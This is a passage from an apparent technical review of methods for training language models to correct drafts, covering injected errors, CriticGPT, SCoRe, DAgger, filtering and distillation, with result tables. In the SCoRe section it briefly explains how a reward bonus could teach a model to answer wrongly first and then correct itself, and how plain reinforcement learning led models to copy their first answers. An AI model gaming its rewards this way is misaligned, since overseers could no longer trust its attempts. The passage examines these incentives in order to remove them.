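None of these experiments trained a separate corrector on injected reasoning errors, so any conclusions about one are inferences. A corrector receives the draft as outside text, which should help it avoid the blind spot. If it is a different model from the drafter, it may also get some steps right that the drafter got wrong. But it would still be trained mostly on errors in easy steps and then have to correct errors in hard ones. If both models tend to fail on the same steps, using a separate corrector may not help much.

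One way to test this would be to have Qwen, after training on injected errors, correct natural mistakes by Gemma and Llama. If it corrected these much more often than its own mistakes, self-correction would be a large part of the problem. If it did equally badly on both, the injected errors would be the more likely cause.

Separating error detection from correction may help. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models mainly failed to detect errors in their own reasoning, and proposes leaving detection to an outside monitor. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the error's location.

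### CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

Artificial errors were more successful in a much larger experiment at OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to comment on errors in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT doesn't rewrite the code, so it is a critic rather than a corrector.

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from ChatGPT answers into which contractors had inserted bugs. The contractors described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

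The researchers tested CriticGPT on natural bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of such answers.

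Critics trained only on unmodified answers did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Inserted bugs may therefore have helped by making the ratings more reliable. Wu and colleagues' method could not benefit in this way because their program already had the right version of every step.

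The source of the bugs still affected what CriticGPT learned. Its critiques tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, they could be less complete than ChatGPT's until the researchers added a search that compared 28 candidates. An early critic also did not significantly help people tell right solutions to hard programming problems from wrong ones. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve these problems, so the wrong solutions contained mistakes at the limit of its ability.

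Three differences from Wu and colleagues' models could explain CriticGPT's success. It was far larger, people tailored each bug to the surrounding code, and it learned from ratings of its own critiques instead of imitating a fixed correction.

### Typed and deleted errors in Reviser

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) combined injected errors with reinforcement learning in models of 100 and 300 million parameters. At each step, the model inserts a token, moves its cursor, deletes the token before the cursor, or stops. In training, each token had a 5% chance of having an error inserted before it. The error was a token from at most four positions away in the same text. The model had to delete it immediately and then insert the right token. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the loss excluded the wrong token. Reinforcement learning then rewarded non-repetitive text to which a larger language model assigned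 a high probability.

To test deletion, Diab planted tokens as if Reviser had just typed them.

| Planted token | Chance that Reviser deletes it next |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the previous token | 85–87% |
| Token from nearby text, as in training | 51–53% |
| Random token | 14–19% |
| Plausible substitute chosen by GPT-2 | 5% |
| Correct token | 4% |

The source of the wrong tokens affected which mistakes the model deleted. In shorter training runs without reinforcement learning, models trained with nearby tokens as errors deleted 82% of repeats and 16% of random tokens. Models trained with tokens drawn at random according to how common they are deleted 15% of repeats and 43% of random tokens, and those trained with plausible substitutes from GPT-2 deleted only 10% and 9%. The injected errors therefore taught the model to delete, while reinforcement learning made the finished texts less repetitive.

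Reviser did better in ordinary writing, without planted errors. GPT-2 assigned a probability below 1% to 68% of the tokens Reviser deleted and 23% of those it kept. When Reviser replaced a token, the new one was usually more likely. Reviser could therefore remove some unlikely words it had written, but the test with planted tokens suggests that it would miss most plausible mistakes.

Diab also trained a separate corrector, Reviser-Edit, which uses the same cursor to edit a finished draft. Its training data mixed human edits, artificial grammar errors and pairs written by language models. It scored higher than a rewriting model of the same size on a general editing test and needed a third as many steps, but the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar. Reviser-Edit also did better on artificially damaged text, which Diab attributes to similar repairs in its training data.

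## A model's own wrong and right attempts as pairs

Injected errors can differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, even when the two look alike. Developers can avoid this by collecting a model's own wrong attempts and pairing them with right ones. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a model learns to correct itself from such pairs. The model wrote both the draft and the correction, with no outside information about whether the draft was right.

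### Two ways to pair the attempts

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct the error, if there was one. They gave the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong. They then built two training sets from many records of these paired attempts.

The first set follows STaR, an earlier method for training a model on its own successful solutions. It keeps only the records in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, so each correction is a revision of its draft. Kumar and colleagues repeated the collection and training three times. The second set, Pair-SFT, joins a wrong attempt to a separate right attempt at the same problem, as Welleck and colleagues did. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training with the usual loss.

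The untrained model fixes only about a tenth of its wrong answers, so STaR discards most of the records. Pair-SFT can use any wrong attempt at a problem that the model also solved at least once.

The table shows results on 500 test problems. Kumar and colleagues report changed answers as shares of all problems. The fix rate is the share changed from wrong to right divided by the share of first attempts that were wrong, and the break rate is the share changed from right to wrong divided by the share of first attempts that were right.

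| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24.4% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% | 25.5% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 57.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 62.3% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | – |

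The second attempt lowers accuracy by 11.2 points without training and raises it by 1.8 points after Pair-SFT, an improvement of 13 points. Of that improvement, 12.2 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 0.8 from fixing more wrong answers. The model therefore mostly learned from the pairs to leave right answers alone, although every draft in the training set was wrong.

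The model may have learned this by becoming less likely to edit at all. Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between first and second attempts. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote much of its solution, but the fine-tuned models mostly made small changes or none.

### Adding right-to-right pairs

STaR's high break rate suggested that the model hadn't learned when a change was needed. Kumar and colleagues therefore added pairs in which both attempts were right. These pairs are similar to unchanged pairs.

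The addition cut STaR's break rate from 35.4% to 4.1% and raised its second-attempt accuracy by almost 13 points. But it also cut the fix rate by more than half, so the second attempt solved only two more problems out of 500 than the first.

Pair-SFT stopped correcting altogether. No answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. It still had the highest final accuracy in the table because its first attempts were slightly better, so a developer who looked only at final accuracy would have chosen it.

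Pair-SFT already had a low break rate, so it had less to gain from right-to-right pairs. Their proportion probably matters too, as it did for unchanged pairs in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no tests. Kumar and colleagues report only one mixture for each method, and a smaller share of these pairs might have preserved some of Pair-SFT's corrections.

### Old drafts and current drafts

To find out why Pair-SFT gained so little, Kumar and colleagues tested the model during training on two sets of first attempts. The original model wrote one set before training began, and this set stayed fixed. The model being trained wrote the other, so those drafts changed as it learned.

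The model got better at correcting the fixed drafts but substantially worse at correcting its own current drafts. Memorising the training problems can't fully explain the difference, because the model also improved slightly on fixed drafts for problems outside the training set.

Pair-SFT's first-attempt accuracy ended within 0.2 points of the untrained model's, so it had about as many mistakes to fix as before training, though they were probably different ones. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that training removed the easy mistakes and left only hard ones.

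Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs have long known about this problem. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result that a learner with probability ε of making a mistake in the situations an expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and each can put it in an unfamiliar situation where it keeps failing for up to T more steps. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the limit is 100 mistakes, whereas the expected number would be one if mistakes did not compound.

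Their solution, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the training set, trains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. Additional laps by a human expert did not help the ordinary learner, because the laps were all similar and included no examples of returning from the edge. With the same amount of new data per round, the driver trained with DAgger no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that test, only the previous letter in the input depended on the learner's own output,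 so its mistakes had less effect on its next input.

Recent work applies the same idea to language-model agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes training a student model on a teacher model's actions in situations that the student increasingly reaches by itself. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a stronger model takes over partway through the student's attempt. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the stronger model then found and fixed it.

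### SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues had no expert to consult, but they could check final answers automatically. Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has the model write new first and second attempts throughout training and rewards the correct ones.

Training on the model's current drafts was not enough to teach it to correct them. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. A model can earn a high reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its mistakes or by writing the best first answer it can and then copying it, and ordinary training led to the second strategy.

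SCoRe discourages copying in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The model can't raise its reward by improving the first attempt, so it has to learn to revise that attempt in the second. In the second stage, each attempt earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second attempt also gets a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is 10.

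| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The bonus could train a model to give a wrong answer first and then correct it, since a correction earns far more than two right answers. SCoRe removes this incentive by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. A wrong first attempt therefore loses a point and gets no share of the later bonus.

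On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers and broke 2.3% of its right ones. At those rates, a second attempt would stop raising accuracy once first-attempt accuracy reached about 86%. SCoRe fixed 29 answers and broke 7, while Pair-SFT fixed 27 and broke 18. SCoRe's advantage in correction therefore comes mostly from preserving right answers, though it also had fewer wrong answers to fix.

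Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6% gain in self-correction, which is the difference between SCoRe's 4.4-point gain on the second attempt and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss. SCoRe's final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's, but 7.6 of those points were already present in the first attempt.

They also removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
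|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on first attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Using STaR in the second stage lowered final accuracy by six points. Accuracy still rose 2.2 points between attempts, the same gain as in the version without the first stage, so preventing collapse seems to matter about as much as using reinforcement learning. These gains are small in absolute terms, since 2.2 points is 11 problems.

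In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues added first attempts by the original model to the training. The current model wrote new corrections for them, and the reward depended on how well it did. The researchers found that reusing old drafts this way could help substantially when data were limited.

### Cheaper training and harder tests

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to write new attempts throughout training. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, tried to get similar results from attempts collected once. The original model tries each problem up to five times, with a message after every wrong answer that it was incorrect. An attempt sequence gets a higher return R if it reaches the right answer sooner, and loses some for repeated answers. The new model then trains on the last answer in each sequence, with a weight proportional to

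exp(R/β)

The main experiments set β to 0.1, so raising R by 0.1 multiplies the weight by about 2.7. As a result, quick successes get most of the weight and failures get almost none.

After DRIFT training, Qwen2.5-3B solved an average of 60.5% of problems within five attempts across six tests. It solved 54.9% after ordinary training on correction sequences, 55.1% with STaR, 57.4% with SCoRe and 60.2% with UFO, a reinforcement learning method that also uses five attempts. With Llama 3.1 8B, UFO did slightly better than DRIFT, at 56.1% against 55.6%. Well-chosen weights can therefore make up for much of the apparent disadvantage of fixed data. Collecting new attempts once, halfway through training, improved results modestly further.

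This test is much easier than Kumar and colleagues' because the model is told when its answer is wrong and stops when it is right, so it can never change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, it can also guess by elimination, as Mu and colleagues observed. SCoRe was also at a disadvantage because it trained with only two attempts.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, gave SCoRe a harder test by presenting models with arguments against the answers. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with their own version of the method. To make the comparison fair, they gave each model the same first answers and the same arguments, written by 17 challengers.

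| Model and training | Keeps a right answer against a wrong argument | Accepts a right argument against a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% |

SCoRe improved both models' first answers but did little to help them defend right ones. It did not train them on opposing arguments, and these training runs lasted 250 and 100 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original MATH experiment. A low break rate under one instruction may therefore not carry over to another kind of challenge. Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, has the model argue against its answer, judge the argument and then answer again. It made the models much better at keeping right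 answers, but they also rejected more good arguments.

### What changes with a separate corrector

A separate corrector doesn't write its own drafts, so training it doesn't change the mistakes it will receive as long as the drafter stays the same. Drafts collected before training remain representative if the prompts and the drafter's settings also stay the same. In Ross and colleagues' notation, T is 1 because the corrector acts only once per draft, so the two limits, T²ε and Tε, are equal.

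Kumar and colleagues' programming experiment comes closest to this case. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and had it repair wrong programs written by another model, PaLM 2. They also tested it on its own programs for HumanEval.

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Own programs, first attempt | Own programs, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
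| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

Pair-SFT is nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing PaLM 2's programs, but it makes the model's own programs worse. Fixed pairs may therefore be good enough for a separate corrector, even when another model wrote the training drafts. However, all of PaLM 2's programs were wrong, so that test could not measure the break rate. The two tests differed in their tasks as well as their drafter. PaLM 2's programs were for MBPP tasks, like those in training, while the model's own programs were for HumanEval, a different set.

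A separate corrector also can't take the shortcut of improving the first answer, as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did. It can still learn to copy if too many of its training pairs leave the draft unchanged.

The problem of old drafts returns when a developer replaces the drafter, or when the corrector runs several times on its own output. Over ten attempts on MATH, Pair-SFT did not improve after the second attempt. SCoRe improved slightly after the second and then levelled off, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the drafts becoming less like those in training.

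### New translation drafts at every step

SCoRe differs from Pair-SFT in both its drafts and its training method, so comparing them doesn't show how much drafts from the current model contribute. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these two effects in machine translation. At each training step, the same model writes eight drafts of a sentence and eight edits of each draft.

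An edit's reward combines COMETKiwi, a learned quality score that needs no reference translation, and a measure of overlap with the reference. A draft's reward is the average reward of its eight edits, so the model learns to write drafts that lead to good final versions.

Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to edit English–Finnish translations, using either new drafts or drafts collected in advance. Training on new drafts led to clearly better COMETKiwi scores and slightly better overlap with the references, even though the other version had 7,000 extra editing examples. The reward for copying may also have differed between the two versions, so the age of the drafts might not explain the whole gap.

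The full method also beat MT-R1-Zero, which trains on translation alone. Starting from Qwen3-8B and using the same number of sampled texts, it scored 67.9 on COMETKiwi for English–Finnish, compared with 62.2 for MT-R1-Zero and 51.9 without training. Its score also rose on XCOMET, which was not part of the reward. For Chinese–English, though, ratings from one of the two language-model judges showed almost no difference. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues don't know whether the method would help with mathematics or code.

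An edit that leaves the draft unchanged gets no reward if the draft's quality score is below 0.95. This prevents the model from copying weak drafts, but it can also penalise leaving a decent one alone. In one Finnish example, the draft correctly expressed a woman's concern about the loss of food. One edit copied the draft, and another replaced "loss" with a misspelled word for "use". The copied draft had a quality score of 0.88, so by the stated rule the copy would get no reward, while the worse edit would get a combined reward of 0.88. A corrector trained this way might change too many good drafts.

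### Corrections in the model's own style

Training on new drafts gives a corrector the kind of input it will receive in use. The corrections can still be unlike anything the corrector would write, and training teaches it to copy their style as well as their fixes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, measure how well each token fits a model with the score

φ = log p + H

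p is the probability the model gives the token, and H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is at that point. For text the model samples itself, φ averages zero. Suppose four words are equally likely. Each has a probability of 0.25, but H is about 1.39 and log p about −1.39, so φ is 0 and any of the four words fits. If the model instead gives one word 97% and three others 1% each, φ is about −4.4 for each of the unlikely words.

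Hinted Decoding rewrites reference solutions by having the model compute two sets of probabilities for each token, one with the reference and one without. The probabilities computed with the reference mostly decide the token when they are confident, but the others have more influence when they are uncertain, which is often a matter of style. The model writes its final answer without seeing the reference, so faulty reasoning should lead to a wrong answer that a check can remove.

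Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 lowered its accuracy on competition maths from 33.5% to 30.1%. Training it on the rewritten solutions, together with its own solutions that were already correct, raised accuracy to 36.6%. Training on its own correct solutions alone raised accuracy to only 33.9%.

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a rewriter with reinforcement learning. The rewriter gets a reward only if the rewrite's final answer and reasoning pass a check. The reward is higher if the original model would be likely to write the rewrite without seeing the reference, and if the rewrite differs in meaning from other rewrites. When a rewrite fails the check, the original reference stays in the training set.

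Ordinary training raised Llama 3.2 3B's average maths score from 18.9 to 21.8 but lowered its average on general tests from 45.2 to 37.3. Training with rewritten references raised the maths score slightly less, to 21.1, but lowered the general score only to 43.2, so rewriting mainly helped preserve what the model could already do.

Neither of these experiments trained a corrector, and both methods leave the drafts out of the training examples. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) comes closer to draft–correction pairs. The model revises its own draft while it can see the reference, then trains to produce the accepted version directly from the prompt. Keeping the draft in the example would give a pair with a real mistake and a correction in the model's own words. The reference could supply knowledge the model lacked when it wrote the draft, so the pairs could include problems it never solves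 by itself, which STaR and Pair-SFT have to leave out.

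## How the source of the pairs limits the corrector

The source of the pairs determines which mistakes a corrector practises on and how good the answers it imitates are.

| Source of the correction | Where the mistakes come from | What sets the quality of the correction | What the pairs never show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edit | The drafter | The editor's skill and care | How to repair a mistake that the editor overlooked | Tens of thousands of edits for each new field |
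| Reference answer | The drafter | The skill of the reference's author | Which differences from the draft are mistakes | Little if references exist, plus extra training runs for folds |
| Stronger model's rewrite | The drafter | The stronger model and its instructions | How to repair a mistake that the stronger model also makes | Fees or computing time for every rewrite |
| Higher-scoring sample | The drafter, and later the corrector | The value function | A right answer to a problem that neither model ever solves | Many attempts per prompt and a reliable score |
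| Corruption of a good answer | A program or a trained breaker | The original answer | Mistakes that the program or breaker doesn't make | Little per pair, but realistic damage requires real examples |

### Why imitation has a ceiling

Suppose an editor repairs a certain mistake in 70% of the drafts that contain it and misses it in the rest. A corrector trained on these pairs to the lowest possible loss gives the repaired version a probability of 70%. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it also leaves the mistake in 30% of drafts, because it has learned the editor's oversights along with the repairs.

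Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this for a model trained on answers from k experts. Let R₁ to Rₖ be the experts' average scores. If every expert supplies an equal share of the answers to each question, a perfect imitator scores

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the imitator never outperforms the best expert. The proof holds even for a model with unlimited data and the capacity to learn any pattern in it, so a bigger dataset or model would not remove this limit.

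The source of the pairs limits the quality of a corrector's repairs rather than of its whole answer, since much of the answer may come straight from the draft. Aligner, for instance, often copied most of a draft and added some advice. If the drafts come from a better model than those used in training, such a corrector can produce better answers than any in its training set.

A corrector can become better than the source of its training pairs in four ways. The mistakes of several editors can cancel out, a filter can remove bad corrections, exploration can find better ones, and the corrector may already have abilities that the pairs don't teach.

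### Mistakes that cancel out

The proof assumes that the model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned. Many systems instead pick the most probable answer, which works like a majority vote among the experts. If five experts each make the right decision 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 experts, it is right 98% of the time.

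Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small language models on the moves of human games, without any information about which moves were good. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. When the models nearly always chose their most probable move, both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where an individual player might blunder but most players would not.

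A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers found less variety in these players' moves and suggested that there were fewer individual mistakes to cancel out.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated experts wrote about a world of invented facts. Each expert was right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the others. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the experiment assigned each expert's mistakes independently of the others', and Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions.

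Editors share habits too. If 60% of them overlook a fluent mistranslation, a corrector that always picks the most probable output will never fix it, even though 40% of the training examples containing it show the fix.

The vote can also fail when most editors agree that something is wrong but disagree about how to fix it. Suppose 40% of editors would leave a stiff phrase alone, and the other 60% would reword it in six equally common ways. Each rewording has a probability of 10%, so the most probable output is the unchanged phrase. This could help explain why one of the correctors that Wijesiri and colleagues trained on literary translations copied most drafts that needed an edit, but they did not test this explanation.

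With several edits of the same draft, a developer could see how much editors agree. Sarti and colleagues collected such edits but did not train a corrector on them, so their experiment doesn't show whether a corrector would benefit.

### What a filter can and cannot remove

Filtering the pairs raises the limit on how good the corrector can get, because it changes what the corrector imitates. For example, if a stronger model rewrites 100 drafts, a filter can discard every rewrite in which it detects a fault, so the corrector learns only from the rest.

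| Rewrites | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 70 |
| With a fault that the filter detects | 24 | 0 |
| With a fault that the filter misses | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |
| Share that is sound | 70% | 92% |

A corrector that perfectly imitated the remaining rewrites would be right 92% of the time on similar drafts, compared with 70% for the model that wrote them. However, all six rewrites with undetected faults remain, and their share has risen from 6% to 7.9%. In general, a filter that removes a share d of the rewrites raises the share with undetected faults from u to u/(1 − d).

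Running the same filter again removes nothing more, and collecting more rewrites adds undetected faults at the same rate. A second filter helps only if it detects different faults. The problem is worse on hard drafts, where fewer rewrites are sound. If 10 of 100 rewrites are sound and the filter detects faults in 84, it keeps 16, of which six are faulty.

Part of the apparent gain may also come from losing the harder drafts. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions written by a stronger model, keeping only those that passed automatically generated tests. Requiring two passed tests instead of one improved the trained model by about three percentage points, but requiring more made it worse. The stricter filters also removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

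In a separate comparison, a training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems led to results about six points better than one with those shares reversed. The solutions in both sets had to pass only 60% of their tests. Filtering loosely, by accepting solutions that passed 70% of their tests, helped when the tests were thorough and hurt when they were basic.

Gureja and colleagues also had people examine the generated tests, and they found substantial errors and gaps. A corrector trained on code that passes such tests can learn bad repairs and miss good ones that the tests wrongly rejected.

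Filter quality matters in other tasks too. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that weaker filters generally led to worse models and that a filter with access to the true answers gave the best results. With one imperfect filter, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

### Exploration and scoring

Filtering can only select from existing answers, while exploration adds the corrector's own rewrites to them. In Welleck and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, exploration helped a corrector more than double the drafter's accuracy, even though the drafter had produced the first corrections.

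The extra information comes from the value function, which uses known answers that Welleck and colleagues never give the corrector. Each round therefore provides new evidence about which of the corrector's attempts work.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses where such cycles lead. In its mathematical model, a system estimates a set of unknown quantities, generates artificial data from its estimate, and retrains on the data that a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts data that roughly agree with its own estimate.

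A single round can improve the system because the verifier removes some of the system's random errors, but over many rounds the system's estimate converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the final estimate. If the verifier's estimate is biased, the early gains level off and can reverse.

The proof covers only linear regression, a simple statistical model, but similar patterns appeared in image generation and in a small language model that summarised news. In the image test, a model trained on only 500 handwritten digits produced much clearer ones after 40 filtered rounds, but its output deteriorated badly without the filter.

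By analogy, repeated exploration should move a corrector towards whatever its value function rewards. If the function checks only the final number, this includes reaching the right number by bad reasoning. Exploration can produce better answers than the originals, but it can't teach the corrector to avoid faults that the function doesn't measure, except by accident.

### Abilities the corrector already has

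The ceiling also depends on the corrector learning everything from the pairs. A language model has already learned much from pretraining, and the pairs may only teach it when to use that knowledge. Pair-SFT, for example, mostly taught Gemini not to change its correct answers. In Vernikos and colleagues' grammar experiment, an 11-billion-parameter T5 outscored PaLM even without PaLM's drafts, so a corrector of that size could use its own knowledge to improve those drafts.

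Abreu and colleagues describe a related case, in which a model combines facts from different experts. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, a model trained on both could name the capital of the person's birth country, which neither expert could do alone. A corrector could similarly use a term it learned from one editor in a kind of sentence that only another editor had corrected.

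Developers can't easily plan around this exception because they don't know in advance which abilities training will bring out. Training can also damage abilities, so the corrector may end up well below the ceiling.

### Corrections that depend on missing information

A corrector can fall short because the person or model that wrote the corrections had information the corrector lacks. For example, the translators who edited LangMark had the client's glossary, and those who edited APEX-VW had the whole document.

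Suppose two clients use different translations of "virtual ward". One client accounts for 60% of the documents and the other for 40%, and nothing in the prompt or the draft identifies the client. An editor with the right glossary is correct every time. A corrector that always chooses the more common translation is right 60% of the time, and one that draws from its learned probabilities is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. More pairs can't close this gap, but adding the client's name to the prompt could.

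Correction pairs can do harm when the corrections rely on information the corrector lacks, even if it could have worked that information out. For example, a good enough mathematician could derive everything in a reference solution from the problem. But someone who has read the solution can go straight to the faulty line in a draft, while the corrector has to find it. Training on that person's corrections teaches the corrector to make confident changes without teaching it how to search for errors.

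*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a training method with the same imbalance. A model answers a problem, and a copy that can also read the solution calculates how likely each next token should be. The model then trains to match the copy's probabilities. If the solution reveals too much, the model can memorise shortcuts that won't be available in use. The review cites losses of up to 17% in models trained for long reasoning.

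*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces such losses to a change in how the models reason. A copy of the model that sees detailed extra information expresses little uncertainty, and the trained model learns to do the same. This quickly improved results on familiar kinds of problems but worsened them on new ones, where it helps to doubt a step and try another. Performance fell by up to 40%.

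Neither work involved training a separate corrector, but the risk applies to any correction written with access to the solution. Such information is harmless if the corrector will also have it when it is used. Tandon and colleagues' script corrector, for instance, received written feedback in both training and testing, and did far better than the version without feedback.

### Corrections that are too hard to learn

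Even when a corrector has all the necessary information, a stronger model's rewrites may be too hard for it to learn. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, using models that solve maths problems from scratch. They trained ten student models on different teachers' solutions to the same 7,500 problems. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests for students from the Qwen2.5 family. The last two columns compare short solutions with long ones that include more reflection, both written by 32-billion-parameter teachers.

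| Student's parameters | Small teacher (3 billion) | Large teacher (72 billion) | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 14.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.7% | 43.4% | 40.3% |
| 7 billion | 42.3% | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| 32 billion | 53.0% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 73.0% |

Long solutions helped the largest student by almost 14 points and hurt the three smallest. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. Li and colleagues place the boundary for both effects at about 3 billion parameters, but the 3-billion-parameter student did slightly better with the large teacher.

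Knowledge of the subject also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths had less trouble with difficult solutions than a general model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, more than when trained on either kind alone.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) used the same data and code as the original comparison but also tested the students before training. In most cases, training had made them worse, so the original comparison largely measured which solutions did less damage. It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

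They then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers were much better than the students, and let each teacher contribute every problem it solved. Training now helped on most tasks. Where it did, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher on eight of eleven tasks, but did better with the teacher that wrote shorter solutions on only two of ten. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

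Much of this advantage came from the number of examples. On the two tasks where the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many examples, its lead largely disappeared when both teachers were limited to the same problems. The test sets had only about 100 questions per task and most results come from a single run, so the counts are approximate.

The two experiments are compatible because a stronger model can correct more drafts even though each of its corrections may be harder to learn. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes two teachers that both solved about 59% of problems but had different effects. One had learned to write shorter solutions, and using it lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. The suggested reason is that the short solutions left out steps that the smaller student needed.

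A developer can look for this problem before training. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave student models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and had them finish it four times from each point. The share of successful attempts measures how well a student can follow that solution. It averaged 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. On the solutions hardest for the smallest student, the averages were 48.0% and 84.8%.

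The same test could work for corrections if an untrained corrector were given the prompt, the draft and the first part of the correction. A low success rate would suggest that the correction contains a step the corrector can't follow. Corrections that stay close to the draft should be easier to learn, because the corrector can copy most of the reasoning and only has to produce the repair. That is an inference, since all of these experiments trained models to answer without a draft.

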